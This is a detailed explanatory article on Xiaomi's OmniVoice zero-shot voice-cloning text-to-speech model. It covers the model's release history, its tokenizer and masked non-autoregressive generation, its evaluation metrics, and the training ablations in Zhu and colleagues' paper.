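# OmniVoice: Xiaomi's Open Voice-Cloning Model for 646 Languages

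## What is OmniVoice and where did it come from?

OmniVoice is a text-to-speech (TTS) model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. It turns written text in 646 languages into spoken audio, and its main use is imitating a particular person's voice. A user provides a few seconds of recorded speech and a written sentence, and OmniVoice produces audio of the sentence in that speaker's voice. Xiaomi published the model in spring 2026 for anyone to download and run, under a licence that bars commercial use of the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model.

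To clone a voice with OmniVoice, a user needs only a short recording of it and the text to be read. The example in the model card for k2-fsa's *OmniVoice* (k2-fsa is the name under which the developers publish their code) takes a sound file, its transcript, and the text "Hello, this is a test of zero-shot voice cloning." It produces a second sound file, at 24,000 samples per second, in which the voice from the first file reads the new text. The recording to imitate is called the reference clip, or the prompt in research papers. Xiaomi AI Lab's *OmniVoice Demo*, a web page for trying the model without writing code, recommends a clip of 3 to 10 seconds. If the user leaves out the transcript, version 0.1.0 of the software package, k2-fsa's *OmniVoice*, uses the speech recogniser Whisper to produce one.

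Researchers call this zero-shot voice cloning because the model imitates a speaker from one short recording, with no further training on that speaker. The older method was to collect many recordings of one person and train or adjust a model on them, which took time and usually required the person's cooperation. The recording and the new text can also be in different languages. Xiaomi Tech's *OmniVoice*, the company's own presentation of the model, gives the example of a Chinese recording used to produce Japanese and Korean speech.

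### Released at the end of March, announced in May

OmniVoice was released on 31 March 2026, according to 정상록 (2026) in *OmniVoice*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community. That is about five weeks before the May date that press reports often give. *OmniVoice* by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), the paper that describes the model's design and tests, is listed under 1 April on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights (*OmniVoice*, 2026). The next day Sun (2026), in *2026.4.2-OmniVoice*, a Chinese digest of AI news, linked to the code and weights and judged the cloning good enough to compete with IndexTTS 2, another Chinese voice-cloning model. Within three weeks of its release, OmniVoice had more than 460,000 downloads on Hugging Face and 3,775 stars (bookmarks by users) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to 정상록.

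Xiaomi's corporate announcement came after all this, through its official account on the messaging service WeChat. Gizmochina, a news site that covers Chinese electronics, reported the announcement but didn't give its date. The closest dated evidence is on traeai's *什么是 OmniVoice*, a page that collects AI news, which lists a Chinese article about Xiaomi open-sourcing OmniVoice under 7 May 2026. If that article is the WeChat post or a report on it, the announcement came on 7 May or shortly before.

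The May date probably spread because the announcement presented the open-sourcing as news, so anyone who first learned of the model there would assume it had just been released. In a later overview of Xiaomi's AI work, Gizmochina reported that the team open-sourced OmniVoice "in May 2026". The error matters mainly for comparisons with other models. Zhu and colleagues' claim to the broadest language coverage "to date" dates from the end of March, so it doesn't cover rivals that appeared in April or May.

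OmniVoice is separate from MiMo, a family of Xiaomi AI models that also includes speech models. MiMo-V2-TTS came out in March 2026, and MiMo-V2.5-TTS, which also clones voices, followed in late April alongside a wider MiMo release. OmniVoice comes from a group inside Xiaomi's AI Lab with a much longer history in speech.

### The Kaldi team

That group is the Next-gen Kaldi team, named after Kaldi, a free toolkit for building speech recognisers, which turn speech into text, the reverse of TTS. Daniel Povey, listed last of the ten names on the OmniVoice paper, was Kaldi's main developer. *兼容PyTorch!语音识别大牛Daniel Povey正式发布新一代框架Kaldi!* (琰琰, 2021), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, covers his career and the toolkit's history. Kaldi was released in 2011, and by 2021 almost every speech team in industry and universities was using it, including those at Microsoft, Google, MIT and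 Tsinghua.

Povey worked on speech recognition at IBM's and Microsoft's research labs before joining Johns Hopkins University in 2012. He left in 2019. Several large internet companies, including Facebook, tried to hire him, and that October he became Xiaomi's chief speech scientist. He told reporters that Xiaomi had promised to let him keep working on open-source projects. The OmniVoice team has put its code online.

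Povey's first task at Xiaomi was to replace Kaldi. The old code had grown too heavy, and users wanted a toolkit that worked with PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. On 31 August 2021 he presented the replacement, which has three parts that developers can use separately. Lhotse prepares recordings and transcripts for training. Icefall holds the training scripts. The core, k2, handles the graphs a recogniser uses to work out which words, and then which sentence, a series of sounds most probably represents. k2 introduced differentiable operations on these graphs, so a neural network can learn through them and developers no longer have to add the graph after training. 琰琰 reported that the new toolkit had an error rate of 2.57% on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of English audiobook recordings. The k2-fsa account takes its name from k2.

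All of that work was on speech recognition, although Lhotse could already prepare data for speech synthesis too. OmniVoice's direct predecessor is ZipVoice, the team's 2025 voice-cloning model. Eight of ZipVoice's nine authors also co-wrote the OmniVoice paper, and Han Zhu is the first author of both. ZipVoice has about 100 million parameters (numbers learned in training), compared with 800 million for the whole OmniVoice system, and was trained on 100,000 hours of Chinese and English speech. A follow-up, ZipVoice-Dialog, generates spoken dialogue.

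For OmniVoice, Zhu and colleagues reused ZipVoice's schedule for how much of the output to settle at each generation step, and ZipVoice-Dialog's rules for discarding bad transcripts. They changed how the model represents sound, replacing ZipVoice's continuous values with a fixed set of audio tokens that OmniVoice picks from.

### Audio tokens and two ways of generating them

Digital audio is a sequence of numbers, often 24,000 per second. A ten-second sentence at that rate takes 240,000 numbers, far too many for a network to predict one by one with a reasonable amount of compute. An audio tokenizer is a separate network that compresses those numbers into far fewer tokens, each drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and can turn the tokens back into sound. Compression loses some detail, and a single token from a vocabulary of manageable size cannot describe a moment of speech well.

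Tokenizers therefore use several vocabularies in parallel, which researchers call codebooks. OmniVoice's tokenizer has eight. For every moment of sound, it picks one token from each codebook, and the eight tokens together describe that moment, similar to how three values for red, green and blue describe the colour of one dot on a screen. A spoken sentence becomes a grid, with time along one side and the eight codebooks along the other. To speak a new sentence, the model fills such a grid with tokens, and the tokenizer turns the grid back into sound.

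Each cell of the grid takes one token from a finite list, so the task resembles how text models such as chatbots generate words. For each cell, the network computes a probability for every entry in the codebook and chooses one. Systems differ in the order in which they fill the cells.

An autoregressive model generates tokens one at a time, each depending on the ones before it. Most chatbots write text this way. The method is slow for long outputs because each step must wait for the previous one, and an early mistake stays in place and affects everything that follows. A non-autoregressive model generates many tokens at once, usually in a fixed number of rounds, and each position can draw on what comes after it as well as what comes before. Zhu and colleagues credit this approach with higher speed and greater robustness, and both ZipVoice and OmniVoice use it.

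To explain the move from continuous values to tokens, Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Yifan Yang and others, in which non-autoregressive models that work with tokens produced more varied prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) than those that work with continuous values. But the simplest token-based models of this type, which go from text to sound tokens in a single stage, had produced less intelligible speech than more elaborate systems. A model that speaks unclearly in English is unlikely to do better in a language for which it has a few hours of audio, so the team had to solve this problem before it could add hundreds of languages.

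### How researchers score synthetic speech

Listeners should judge whether speech is easy to understand and whether a cloned voice resembles the original. But listening tests are slow and expensive, and finding enough listeners for hundreds of languages is almost impossible, so developers rely mostly on automatic scores.

Word error rate (WER) measures intelligibility. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and a program compares the transcript with the text that the model was supposed to read. It counts the words that the recogniser got wrong (S, for substitutions), left out (D, for deletions) and added (I, for insertions), and divides by the number of words N in the original text:

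WER = (S + D + I) / N

The test sentence on the model card has nine words. If the recogniser transcribes "voice" as "choice", the WER is one in nine, or 11%. Lower is better. Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters, which suits languages such as Chinese that do not put spaces between words. Zhu and colleagues label both WER on test sets that mix the two, so a "WER" for Chinese speech in their results is really a CER.

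Speaker similarity (SIM-o) measures how closely the cloned voice matches the voice in the reference clip. A speaker-recognition network, the kind that can check a caller's identity, turns each recording into a list of numbers, with similar lists for recordings of the same person. SIM-o measures how similar the two lists are, with a maximum of 1. The "o" stands for "original" because the comparison uses the original clip, not a version that has passed through the tokenizer.

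UTMOS is a neural network that estimates how natural speech sounds. Listening tests often measure this by averaging people's ratings from one to five, and UTMOS predicts that average.

None of these scores has a perfect value that real speech reaches. Zhu and colleagues also scored genuine human recordings from three of their test sets, and the results give a sense of scale:

| Genuine recordings from | WER or CER | SIM-o | UTMOS |
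|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech-PC (English) | 1.87% | 0.690 | 4.10 |
| Seed-TTS (English) | 2.14% | 0.734 | 3.52 |
| Seed-TTS (Chinese) | 1.25% | 0.755 | 2.78 |

Two real recordings of the same person score a similarity of 0.69 on the first test set, so a clone that reaches 0.70 there is, by this measure, as close to the clip as the speaker's own voice in another sentence. The sound of the room and the microphone also affects the score. When Zhu and colleagues trained a version of the model to strip noise from the clip, its output became cleaner and its SIM-o fell slightly. UTMOS scores need even more caution. Real Chinese speakers score 2.78 and real English speakers up to 4.10, a gap that must come from the recordings or the network, since all the speech is human. UTMOS is useful for ranking two systems on the same test set but of little use across test sets.

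Error rates also depend on the recogniser, which is the biggest problem with using them for less common languages. On one test of OmniVoice's Cantonese, the error rate was 17.7% with Whisper as the recogniser and 2.3% with SenseVoice-Small. A low error rate is good evidence of clear speech, but a high one can result from either poor speech or a poor recogniser. Recognisers tend to be worst in the languages with the least recorded speech, which are also the languages where OmniVoice most needs testing.

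Zhu and colleagues add human ratings for Chinese and English to the automatic scores. For the comparative mean opinion score (CMOS), listeners rate a sample's quality against another recording from −3 to 3. For the similarity mean opinion score (SMOS), they rate from 0 to 5 how much the cloned voice resembles the clip.

The last common measure is the real-time factor (RTF), which is computing time divided by the length of the audio produced. k2-fsa reports a best RTF of 0.025 for OmniVoice, so the model can generate ten seconds of speech in a quarter of a second.

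### Many languages or any voice

Before OmniVoice, some TTS systems covered a very large number of languages and others could clone a voice, but none did both. Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS), which Meta released in 2023, had the widest coverage and supports more than 1,000 languages. It cannot clone a voice from a clip, and Zhu and colleagues note that it models each language separately.

Cloning models had the opposite limitation. Zhu and colleagues list seven multilingual ones, including Chatterbox, Fish-Speech, CosyVoice 3 and Qwen3-TTS, and say they cover a few dozen languages at most. The languages left out are mainly low-resource ones, which have few transcribed recordings for a model to learn from. Zhu and colleagues name this shortage as one of the main obstacles. To address it, they pooled 50 public collections, totaling 581,000 hours of audio, and trained a single model on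 all of it, with no separate parts for separate languages.

Zhu and colleagues write that OmniVoice covers "over 600" languages, and Xiaomi Tech gives the full count as 646. MMS covers more, so OmniVoice holds the record only among cloning models. Its 646 languages are less than a tenth of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages, although Xiaomi said in its announcement, as Gizmochina reported, that the model can speak "almost any language imaginable". A language's inclusion in the list shows only that the training data contained some speech in it. The widest test that Zhu and colleagues ran covers 102 languages, and they report no measurement of how well OmniVoice speaks the more than 500 others.

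## How does it turn text and a short recording into speech?

OmniVoice's network receives the text, the reference clip and an empty grid for the new speech, all in one sequence. It fills the grid over 32 steps. Before the first step, OmniVoice sets the grid's length using a simple estimate.

### What goes in

According to documentation from Genpio, a company that trained its own speech model on OmniVoice's architecture, the input starts with the language and any instruction about the voice, with the word "None" in place of whatever the user leaves out. The transcript of the clip and the new text follow as one string, with no marker between them. The clip's audio tokens come next, and the target grid comes last. Every cell in the grid holds a mask token, a placeholder for a token that the network has yet to choose.

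The task is therefore like continuing a recording from a script that covers both the recorded part and the rest. The phoonnx developers, who independently repackaged OmniVoice, found that cloning gets noticeably worse without the clip's transcript, probably because the network then has less information for matching sounds to letters.

OmniVoice takes text in its ordinary spelling and splits it into words and pieces of words, using the tokenizer from Qwen3, a family of text language models. TTS systems commonly convert spelling into phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and use rules to write out numbers and abbreviations. Zhu and colleagues skip both steps, so they don't have to write rules for 646 languages, but the network has to learn from recordings how people pronounce "1995" or an irregular spelling.

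The clip's tokens come from Boson AI's Higgs tokenizer. According to the company's *Higgs Audio Tokenizer*, it runs at 25 frames per second, so each time step in the grid covers 40 milliseconds of sound. A four-second clip becomes 100 time steps and, with eight codebooks, 800 tokens. The first codebook gives a rough approximation of the sound, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error.

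Before this, OmniVoice cuts long silences from the clip. If the recording is quiet, it also raises its volume, then lowers the volume of the generated speech by the same factor.

### Setting the length in advance

An autoregressive model can stop when it generates an end token. OmniVoice works on the whole grid at once, so it needs the number of time steps before it starts. It assumes that the speaker will read the new text at the same pace as in the clip:

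D_target = D_prompt × W_target / W_prompt

D_prompt is the length of the clip, and D_target is the length of the new speech. W_prompt and W_target are the weights of the two texts, and a text's weight is the sum of the weights of its characters. Zhu (2026), the code file that contains the estimator, sets a Latin letter at 1.0, which stands for about 40 to 50 milliseconds of speech, and everything else relative to that:

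| Character | Weight |
|---|---|
| Latin, Cyrillic or Greek letter | 1.0 |
| Arabic, Hebrew, Thai or Lao letter | 1.5 |
| Letter in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Khmer or Burmese | 1.8 |
| Japanese kana | 2.2 |
| Korean syllable block | 2.5 |
| Chinese or Ethiopic character | 3.0 |
| Digit | 3.5 |
| Punctuation mark or symbol | 0.5 |
| Space | 0.2 |
| Separate accent or vowel mark | 0 |

Suppose the clip lasts four seconds and the speaker reads "My sister walked down to the harbour to watch the boats come in." The sentence has 51 letters, 12 spaces and a full stop, so its weight is 51 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 53.9. The new text is the test sentence from the model card, "Hello, this is a test of zero-shot voice cloning." It has 38 letters, 8 spaces and 3 punctuation marks, so its weight is 41.1. The estimated duration is 4 × 41.1 / 53.9 = 3.05 seconds, or 76 time steps, so the grid has 608 cells.

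The estimator gives very short texts extra time because it treats any result under 50 time steps as unreliable. It replaces such a length L with 50 × (L/50)^(1/3). With the same clip, the Chinese for "Hello, world!" (你好，世界！) has a weight of 13, from four characters and two punctuation marks. The initial estimate is 24 time steps, just under a second, and the adjustment raises it to 39, or about 1.6 seconds.

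The weights depend only on the script, so English, Finnish, Vietnamese and Yoruba all count as Latin, although a letter doesn't take the same time to say in each. This hardly matters when the clip and the new text are in the same language, because an error in a letter's weight affects both W_target and W_prompt and mostly cancels. But when they differ, the error can affect the length of the speech. If a Chinese clip is used to generate English speech, for example, the length depends directly on the assumption that one Chinese character takes as long to say as three English letters. Some scripts also have poor weights. A Cherokee character stands for a whole syllable, as Japanese kana do, but has the default weight of 1.0.

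Numbers written as digits cause larger errors. "1,000,000" has a weight of 25.5, while "one million", which takes just as long to say, has a weight of 10.2. Digits can also weigh less than the words, as in French, where "99" weighs 7 and "quatre-vingt-dix-neuf" weighs 19.5. The effect is small in a long sentence, but a short text full of prices or dates could get a grid that is much too large or too small. A faulty transcript also causes errors. If a speech recogniser misses half the words in the clip, W_prompt is about half what it should be, and the new speech gets about twice the time it needs.

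The network has to fit the text into whatever grid it gets. Too few time steps tend to produce rushed speech or missing words, and too many tend to produce drawn-out speech or pauses. OmniVoice removes long silences from the finished audio, which hides some of the effect of too many steps, but it never adds time steps later. Users can override the estimate by setting a duration or speed. According to OmniVoice's *Generation Parameters* documentation page, when the estimate exceeds 30 seconds, the software splits the text and generates it in pieces of about 15 seconds.

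### Inside the network

The network represents each position in the sequence as an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. For a text token, it looks up one embedding in a table. An audio time step has eight tokens, so the network looks up eight embeddings, one from each codebook's table, and adds them. A four-second clip and ten seconds of new speech therefore take up 350 positions. If every token had its own position, they would take up 2,800, and the network would need far more computation because it compares every position with every other.

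The main part of the network is a Transformer, the design behind nearly all chatbots. It has the same 28-layer structure as Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 text model, and starts training from that model's weights. In each layer, every position takes in information from other positions, in proportions that the network computes. A text model works from left to right, so each position can draw only on earlier ones, but OmniVoice lets each position draw on later ones too.

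An earlier conversion of OmniVoice by other programmers kept the left-to-right restriction by mistake. The developers of phoonnx found that, on a fixed input, it chose the same token as the original model in only 18% of cases. Their own conversion, without the restriction, matched the original in every case.

After the last layer, there are eight prediction heads, one for each codebook. At each time step, each head assigns probabilities to the 1,024 entries in its codebook. OmniVoice rules out the mask token at this point, so every token it picks represents sound.

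### Filling the grid in 32 steps

The network could fill all 2,000 cells of a ten-second grid at once, but the speech would be poor, because the heads compute the probabilities for each cell separately. For example, if a speaker could stress either of two words in a sentence, the probabilities allow for both options, and a model that filled every cell at once might stress both words or neither. When the model works in several steps, it can choose later tokens that are consistent with the earlier ones.

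A fixed schedule sets the share of cells, r_n, that OmniVoice has filled after step n of N:

r_n = τ(n/N) / (1 + (τ − 1)(n/N))

If τ were 1, this would reduce to n/N, and every step would fill the same number of cells. Zhu and colleagues set τ to 0.1 and N to 32, which leaves most of the cells until late. Halfway through, n/N is 0.5, and r_n is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9.1%. For ten seconds of speech, the formula gives:

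| After step | Share filled | Cells filled so far | Cells filled in this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 3.2% | 65 | 10 |
| 16 | 9.1% | 182 | 20 |
| 24 | 23.1% | 462 | 54 |
| 30 | 60.0% | 1,200 | 217 |
| 31 | 75.6% | 1,512 | 312 |
| 32 | 100% | 2,000 | 488 |

The last step fills about a quarter of the grid. The software rounds up at every earlier step, so in practice the first step fills 7 cells and the last fills 473. The slow start makes sense because the first tokens have little to build on besides the text and the clip, and all later tokens depend on them.

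At each step, the network computes probabilities for every cell that is still empty. OmniVoice takes the most probable entry for each (the argmax) as a candidate, then decides which candidates to keep. ParrotMimic's *ParrotVoice*, a write-up of the mathematics in OmniVoice's source code, gives the score for each cell as

score = (log p − 5c) / 5 + g

Here p is the probability of the candidate, which researchers call the model's confidence. The codebook number c runs from 0 for the coarsest codebook to 7 for the finest, and g is random noise. The 5 that multiplies c is the layer penalty, which favours coarse codebooks. The 5 in the denominator is the temperature, and a higher temperature gives the noise more influence. OmniVoice keeps the candidates with the highest scores and leaves the other cells masked. The schedule sets how many it keeps.

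phoonnx's documentation describes this as filling the most confident cells first. With the default settings, though, the codebook matters much more than confidence. The noise follows a distribution that makes a cell's chance of selection proportional to p^(1/5) × e^(−c). A cell where the network is 90% confident is only about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as one where it is 10% confident. Moving one codebook down the order cuts the chance by a factor of 2.7. Even the largest possible difference in confidence, between certainty and a blind guess among 1,024 entries, changes the chance only fourfold, which is less than the effect of two codebooks.

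So OmniVoice works mostly from coarse to fine. In a ten-second grid, the first codebook has 250 cells. By step 16, OmniVoice has filled only 182 cells in the entire grid, most of them probably in that codebook. Almost all of the hundreds of cells left for the last step are in the finest codebooks, where a wrong choice does the least harm.

The randomness affects only the order in which OmniVoice fills the cells, not the choice of each token. But a different order gives later tokens a different context, so two runs with the same input can still sound different. Zhu and colleagues added the randomness to keep the procedure from settling too early on a poor result.

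Once OmniVoice has filled a cell, it doesn't change it. An early mistake therefore stays, just as in an autoregressive model.

### Strengthening the influence of the text and the clip

A network trained on a lot of speech can produce plausible sound that only loosely matches its input. OmniVoice counters this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. At each step the network runs twice, once on the full input and once on the target grid without the text or the clip. *any-tts 0.1.1*, a Rust reimplementation of OmniVoice, adds each newly filled token to both inputs, so the target grid is the same in both runs.

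OmniVoice then exaggerates the difference between the two results. With a guidance scale of 2, ParrotMimic gives the rule as

log p_guided = log p_with + 2 × (log p_with − log p_without)

followed by a rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take a cell with three possible entries:

| Entry | With text and clip | Without them | After guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 89% |
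| C | 10% | 50% | under 0.1% |

Entry A is the most probable before guidance, but it is almost as probable without the text and the clip. They make entry B four times as likely, so B becomes the most probable after guidance. Because the second run leaves out both the text and the clip, guidance favours entries that match the speaker's voice as well as the right words. This requires a second, shorter run at every step, so 32 steps take 64 runs.

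### What fewer steps cost

Each step takes time, so the number of steps is the main way to trade quality for speed. Zhu and colleagues tested four settings on one English audiobook test set, LibriSpeech-PC, and on the English and Chinese parts of Seed-TTS. The second column below follows from the schedule, and the others give their results:

| Steps | Filled in last step | WER, LibriSpeech-PC | WER, Seed-TTS English | CER, Seed-TTS Chinese | SIM-o, LibriSpeech-PC | UTMOS, LibriSpeech-PC |
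|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14% | 1.28% | 1.60% | 0.81% | 0.729 | 4.30 |
| 32 | 24% | 1.30% | 1.53% | 0.84% | 0.729 | 4.28 |
| 16 | 40% | 1.50% | 1.72% | 0.99% | 0.728 | 4.23 |
| 8 | 59% | 2.02% | 1.94% | 1.58% | 0.713 | 4.02 |

Doubling the steps from 32 to 64 barely improves the results. The small differences between those two rows may be chance, since Zhu and colleagues' main results list an error rate of 1.60% for 32 steps on Seed-TTS English, not 1.53%. With 16 steps, which the documentation suggests for faster generation, error rates are 12 to 18% higher than with 32, but the voice matches the clip about as closely.

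Using eight steps does more damage, nearly doubling the error rate in Chinese and lowering both similarity and naturalness. The last step then fills more than half the grid, and the network predicts each of those tokens independently of the others. Even so, the English error rates stay close to those of real recordings. Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison only in English and Chinese, the two most researched languages. Cutting steps could reduce quality more in a language with ten hours of training audio, since the network's first predictions there are probably worse.

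### From tokens back to sound

When the grid is full after the 32 steps, the Higgs tokenizer's decoder runs once to turn the tokens into audio. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, combines the eight lists at each time step, and expands the result into 960 audio samples.

### One stage or two

OmniVoice goes from text to these tokens in a single stage, while the strongest earlier models of its type used two. Zhu and colleagues compare it with one of these, MaskGCT, a voice-cloning model with 2.2 billion parameters. MaskGCT's first stage turns text into semantic tokens, which mainly represent what someone says and leave out much of how it sounds. Its second stage turns those into acoustic tokens, which contain enough detail to rebuild the audio. Splitting the work this way makes each stage easier to train.

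Zhu and colleagues see two drawbacks in this design. One is error propagation. If the first stage produces semantic tokens for "choice" where the text has "voice", a second stage that relies on those tokens will say "choice" too. The other is an information bottleneck. Semantic tokens are so compact that they lose fine detail, such as a sound's exact timing and timbre, which the second stage has to reconstruct. OmniVoice uses the text and the clip directly when it chooses each token, so neither problem arises between stages.

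The argument is plausible, but the experiments don't test it in isolation. OmniVoice makes fewer errors than MaskGCT when both are trained on the same 100,000 hours of speech (1.57% against 2.26% on LibriSpeech-PC), with fewer than half the parameters. But it also masks tokens differently during training and starts from a text model's weights. When Zhu and colleagues trained it without those weights, the best result on the same test was 2.52%, worse than MaskGCT, although the model still beat MaskGCT on both parts of Seed-TTS. A single stage clearly works, but it doesn't explain the whole improvement.

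OmniVoice still uses some semantic information. Boson AI built the tokenizer for its speech system *Higgs TTS 2*, whose model card describes tokens that capture "both semantic and acoustic features". In the phoonnx files, one network extracts acoustic features from the clip, another extracts semantic features, and a third combines them into the eight tokens. The tokens that OmniVoice learns to predict therefore already contain some of the information that MaskGCT produces in a separate stage. This may well make them easier to predict, but Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the tokenizer with one that captures only acoustic features.

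## How was it trained, and which design choices mattered?

Zhu and colleagues trained OmniVoice to fill gaps in real recordings. For each recording, they had the transcript and the grid of sound tokens. They kept the opening intact as the reference clip and replaced some of the later tokens with mask tokens. The network then predicted the missing tokens, as it does at each step of generation.

OmniVoice's training differs from that of earlier models in which tokens it masks and which weights it starts from. Zhu and colleagues tested both choices with ablations, in which they changed one part of the design and retrained the model to see what that part contributed.

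### The training loss

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. For one recording, Zhu and colleagues define it as

L = − Σ log P(x_{t,c} | X, Y)

The sum runs over the masked cells. x_{t,c} is the correct token at time step t in codebook c, X is the partly masked grid together with the clip, and Y is the text. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 50%, that cell adds 0.69 to the loss. A probability of 1% adds 4.61, and spreading probability equally over all 1,024 entries adds 6.93.

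According to ParrotMimic, the released code gives coarser codebooks more weight in the training loss. It averages the loss within each codebook, then combines the eight averages with weights of 8, 8, 6, 6, 4, 4, 2 and 2, from coarse to fine. The two coarsest codebooks therefore get 40% of the total weight and the two finest get 10%. This is sensible because errors in the coarse codebooks damage the sound most, but Zhu and colleagues leave the weights out of their formula and report no experiment on them.

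The method comes from masked diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masked words over several rounds. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used it to train LLaDA, a text model with 8 billion parameters. For each training text, they drew a masking ratio t at random between 0 and 1 and masked each token with probability t, whereas older masked language models hid a fixed share of the words. With a random ratio, the network trains on texts ranging from nearly complete to nearly blank, so it can later start from a blank one. LLaDA's successor, described in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), keeps the same objective.

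Unlike LLaDA's loss, OmniVoice's isn't corrected for how much of each example is masked. In LLaDA, Nie and colleagues divide each text's loss by the masking probability t, so a text with 10% of its tokens masked counts about as much as one with 90% masked. This correction makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, the standard measure of how improbable a model finds real data. OmniVoice's loss lacks that guarantee and gives more weight to heavily masked recordings. Recordings with over three-quarters of their tokens masked make up a quarter of the total but supply 44% of the tokens in the loss. That may help, because 25 of OmniVoice's 32 generation steps start with more than three-quarters of the tokens still masked.

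### Masking all eight codebooks at once

LLaDA works on a single row of text tokens, but OmniVoice has eight rows of sound tokens, one per codebook. Earlier speech models usually trained on one row at a time. *SoundStorm* (Borsos, Sharifi and colleagues, 2023), a Google model that generates audio tokens, picked one codebook at random for each recording. It left all coarser codebooks visible, hid all finer ones, and masked a random share of the cells in the chosen codebook. Only the masked cells in that codebook counted towards the loss. This matches how SoundStorm generates sound, finishing one codebook before starting the next. *MaskGCT* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) used a similar scheme for its second stage but picked coarse codebooks more often than fine ones.

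OmniVoice's full-codebook random masking is simpler. For each recording, Zhu and colleagues draw a probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and mask each cell of the target grid independently with that probability. All masked cells count towards the loss, whichever codebook they are in.

Ten seconds of target speech form a grid of 250 time steps by eight codebooks, or 2,000 tokens. OmniVoice masks half of them on average, so 1,000 tokens contribute to the loss. SoundStorm chooses one codebook and masks a share of its tokens equal to the cosine of a random angle between 0 and 90 degrees. That share averages 2/π, or 64%, so 159 tokens contribute to the loss. SoundStorm also masks an average of 875 tokens in the finer codebooks, but these don't count toward the loss.

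Full-codebook masking trains on about 6.3 times as many tokens as the alternative scheme. Zhu and colleagues give the figure as eight, the number of codebooks, but that would be correct only if both schemes masked half the cells they train on. The extra tokens add little computation because the network processes the whole sequence either way.

To compare the strategies, Zhu and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on Emilia, a public speech collection whose Chinese and English parts hold about 100,000 hours. They scored each model on LibriSpeech-PC. The token counts below are averages for the ten-second example:

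| Masking strategy | Tokens in the loss | WER | SIM-o | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-codebook random | 1,000 | 1.57% | 0.697 | 4.23 |
| MaskGCT-style | 159 | 2.04% | 0.660 | 4.17 |
| SoundStorm-style | 159 | 3.00% | 0.661 | 4.12 |
| Full-codebook random, loss on one codebook | 125 | 2.85% | 0.648 | 4.22 |

The model in the last row used the same kind of random masks as OmniVoice but was trained on only one codebook per recording. Its error rate is almost twice OmniVoice's and well above that of the MaskGCT-style model. So most of the gain comes from training on all the codebooks together, since random masks aren't better on their own.

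The two per-layer models learn from equally many tokens, but the MaskGCT-style model trains more on the coarse codebooks and makes a third fewer errors than the SoundStorm-style one, with almost the same speaker similarity. Intelligibility seems to depend heavily on how well a model learns the coarse codebooks. *MaskSR* (2024), which describes a model for repairing damaged recordings, independently supports this. It compared SoundStorm's strategy with its own, which predicts all codebooks in parallel, and found that SoundStorm's modelled the first codebook poorly. With eight codebooks, SoundStorm's scheme trains the first one on only one recording in eight, while OmniVoice trains it on every recording.

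A drawback of random masking is that the grids in training don't look like the grids in generation. Halfway through generating ten seconds of speech, most of the 182 filled cells are probably in the first codebook, whereas a training grid with 182 visible cells has about 23 in each codebook. Per-layer masking avoids this mismatch but did worse. A scheme that trained on all codebooks but left more of the coarse tokens visible might do better than both, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test one. They also don't say whether the per-layer models generated speech one codebook at a time, as their training assumes, or by OmniVoice's own procedure. If they used OmniVoice's procedure, the comparison put the per-layer models at an unnecessary disadvantage.

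All four models also trained for the same 300,000 updates (adjustments of the weights). The experiment therefore shows that models learn faster with OmniVoice's masking, but not whether the per-layer models would catch up with longer training.

### Starting from a text model

The second choice was to start training from the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a text model, instead of random weights. Autoregressive speech models had already started from text models, but Zhu and colleagues describe OmniVoice as the first non-autoregressive TTS model to benefit from doing so.

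Qwen3's weights all fit in OmniVoice because the left-to-right restriction is a rule separate from the weights. It still isn't obvious that copying them should work, since Qwen3 learned under that restriction and OmniVoice runs without it.

Zhu and colleagues observe that the text model's knowledge "translates well", but they don't test why. One likely reason is that ordinary spelling is ambiguous. To pronounce "read" correctly, OmniVoice has to use the surrounding words to determine whether the verb is in the past tense. Qwen3 learned to use such clues because they help predict the next word. A model that starts from random weights has to learn them from transcripts, which contain far less text than a language model trains on.

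The order of the input probably helps too. The text comes before the sound, so sound positions draw on text at earlier positions, just as Qwen3 always did. The network has to learn from scratch how to represent and predict sound tokens. It also has to learn to use later words, such as "yesterday" in "I read it yesterday," which determines how "read" is pronounced.

The ablation compared the Qwen3 start with random starts at four learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and a network that starts from random numbers often needs a higher one. The figures are WER for English and CER for Chinese:

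| Starting weights | Peak learning rate | LibriSpeech-PC | Seed-TTS English | Seed-TTS Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0001 | 1.57% | 1.72% | 0.89% |
| Random | 0.0001 | 2.79% | 2.34% | 1.11% |
| Random | 0.0002 | 2.52% | 2.43% | 1.01% |
| Random | 0.0005 | 2.56% | 2.07% | 1.01% |
| Random | 0.001 | 2.72% | 2.29% | 1.02% |

The Qwen3 start did better than the best random start on every test, even though the random starts were tried at four rates and Qwen3 at only one. It reduced errors by 38% on LibriSpeech-PC, 17% on Seed-TTS English and 12% on Seed-TTS Chinese. The Chinese gain is only 0.12 percentage points, or about one character in 800, which is not much more than the 0.07-point gap between the finished model's two published results on Seed-TTS English. The evidence for a benefit is therefore strong in English but weak in Chinese.

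Together, the two ablations show that on LibriSpeech-PC, starting from the Qwen3 weights matters more than using OmniVoice's masking instead of MaskGCT-style masking, but less than using it instead of SoundStorm-style masking. A model with the Qwen3 weights and MaskGCT-style masking has an error rate of 2.04%, compared with 2.52% for one with OmniVoice's masking and the best random start.

### Would the gains carry over to 646 languages?

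All these experiments used Chinese and English speech, and the masking results come only from an English test. The design was made for the 646-language model, but the effect of either choice on the other 644 languages is unknown.

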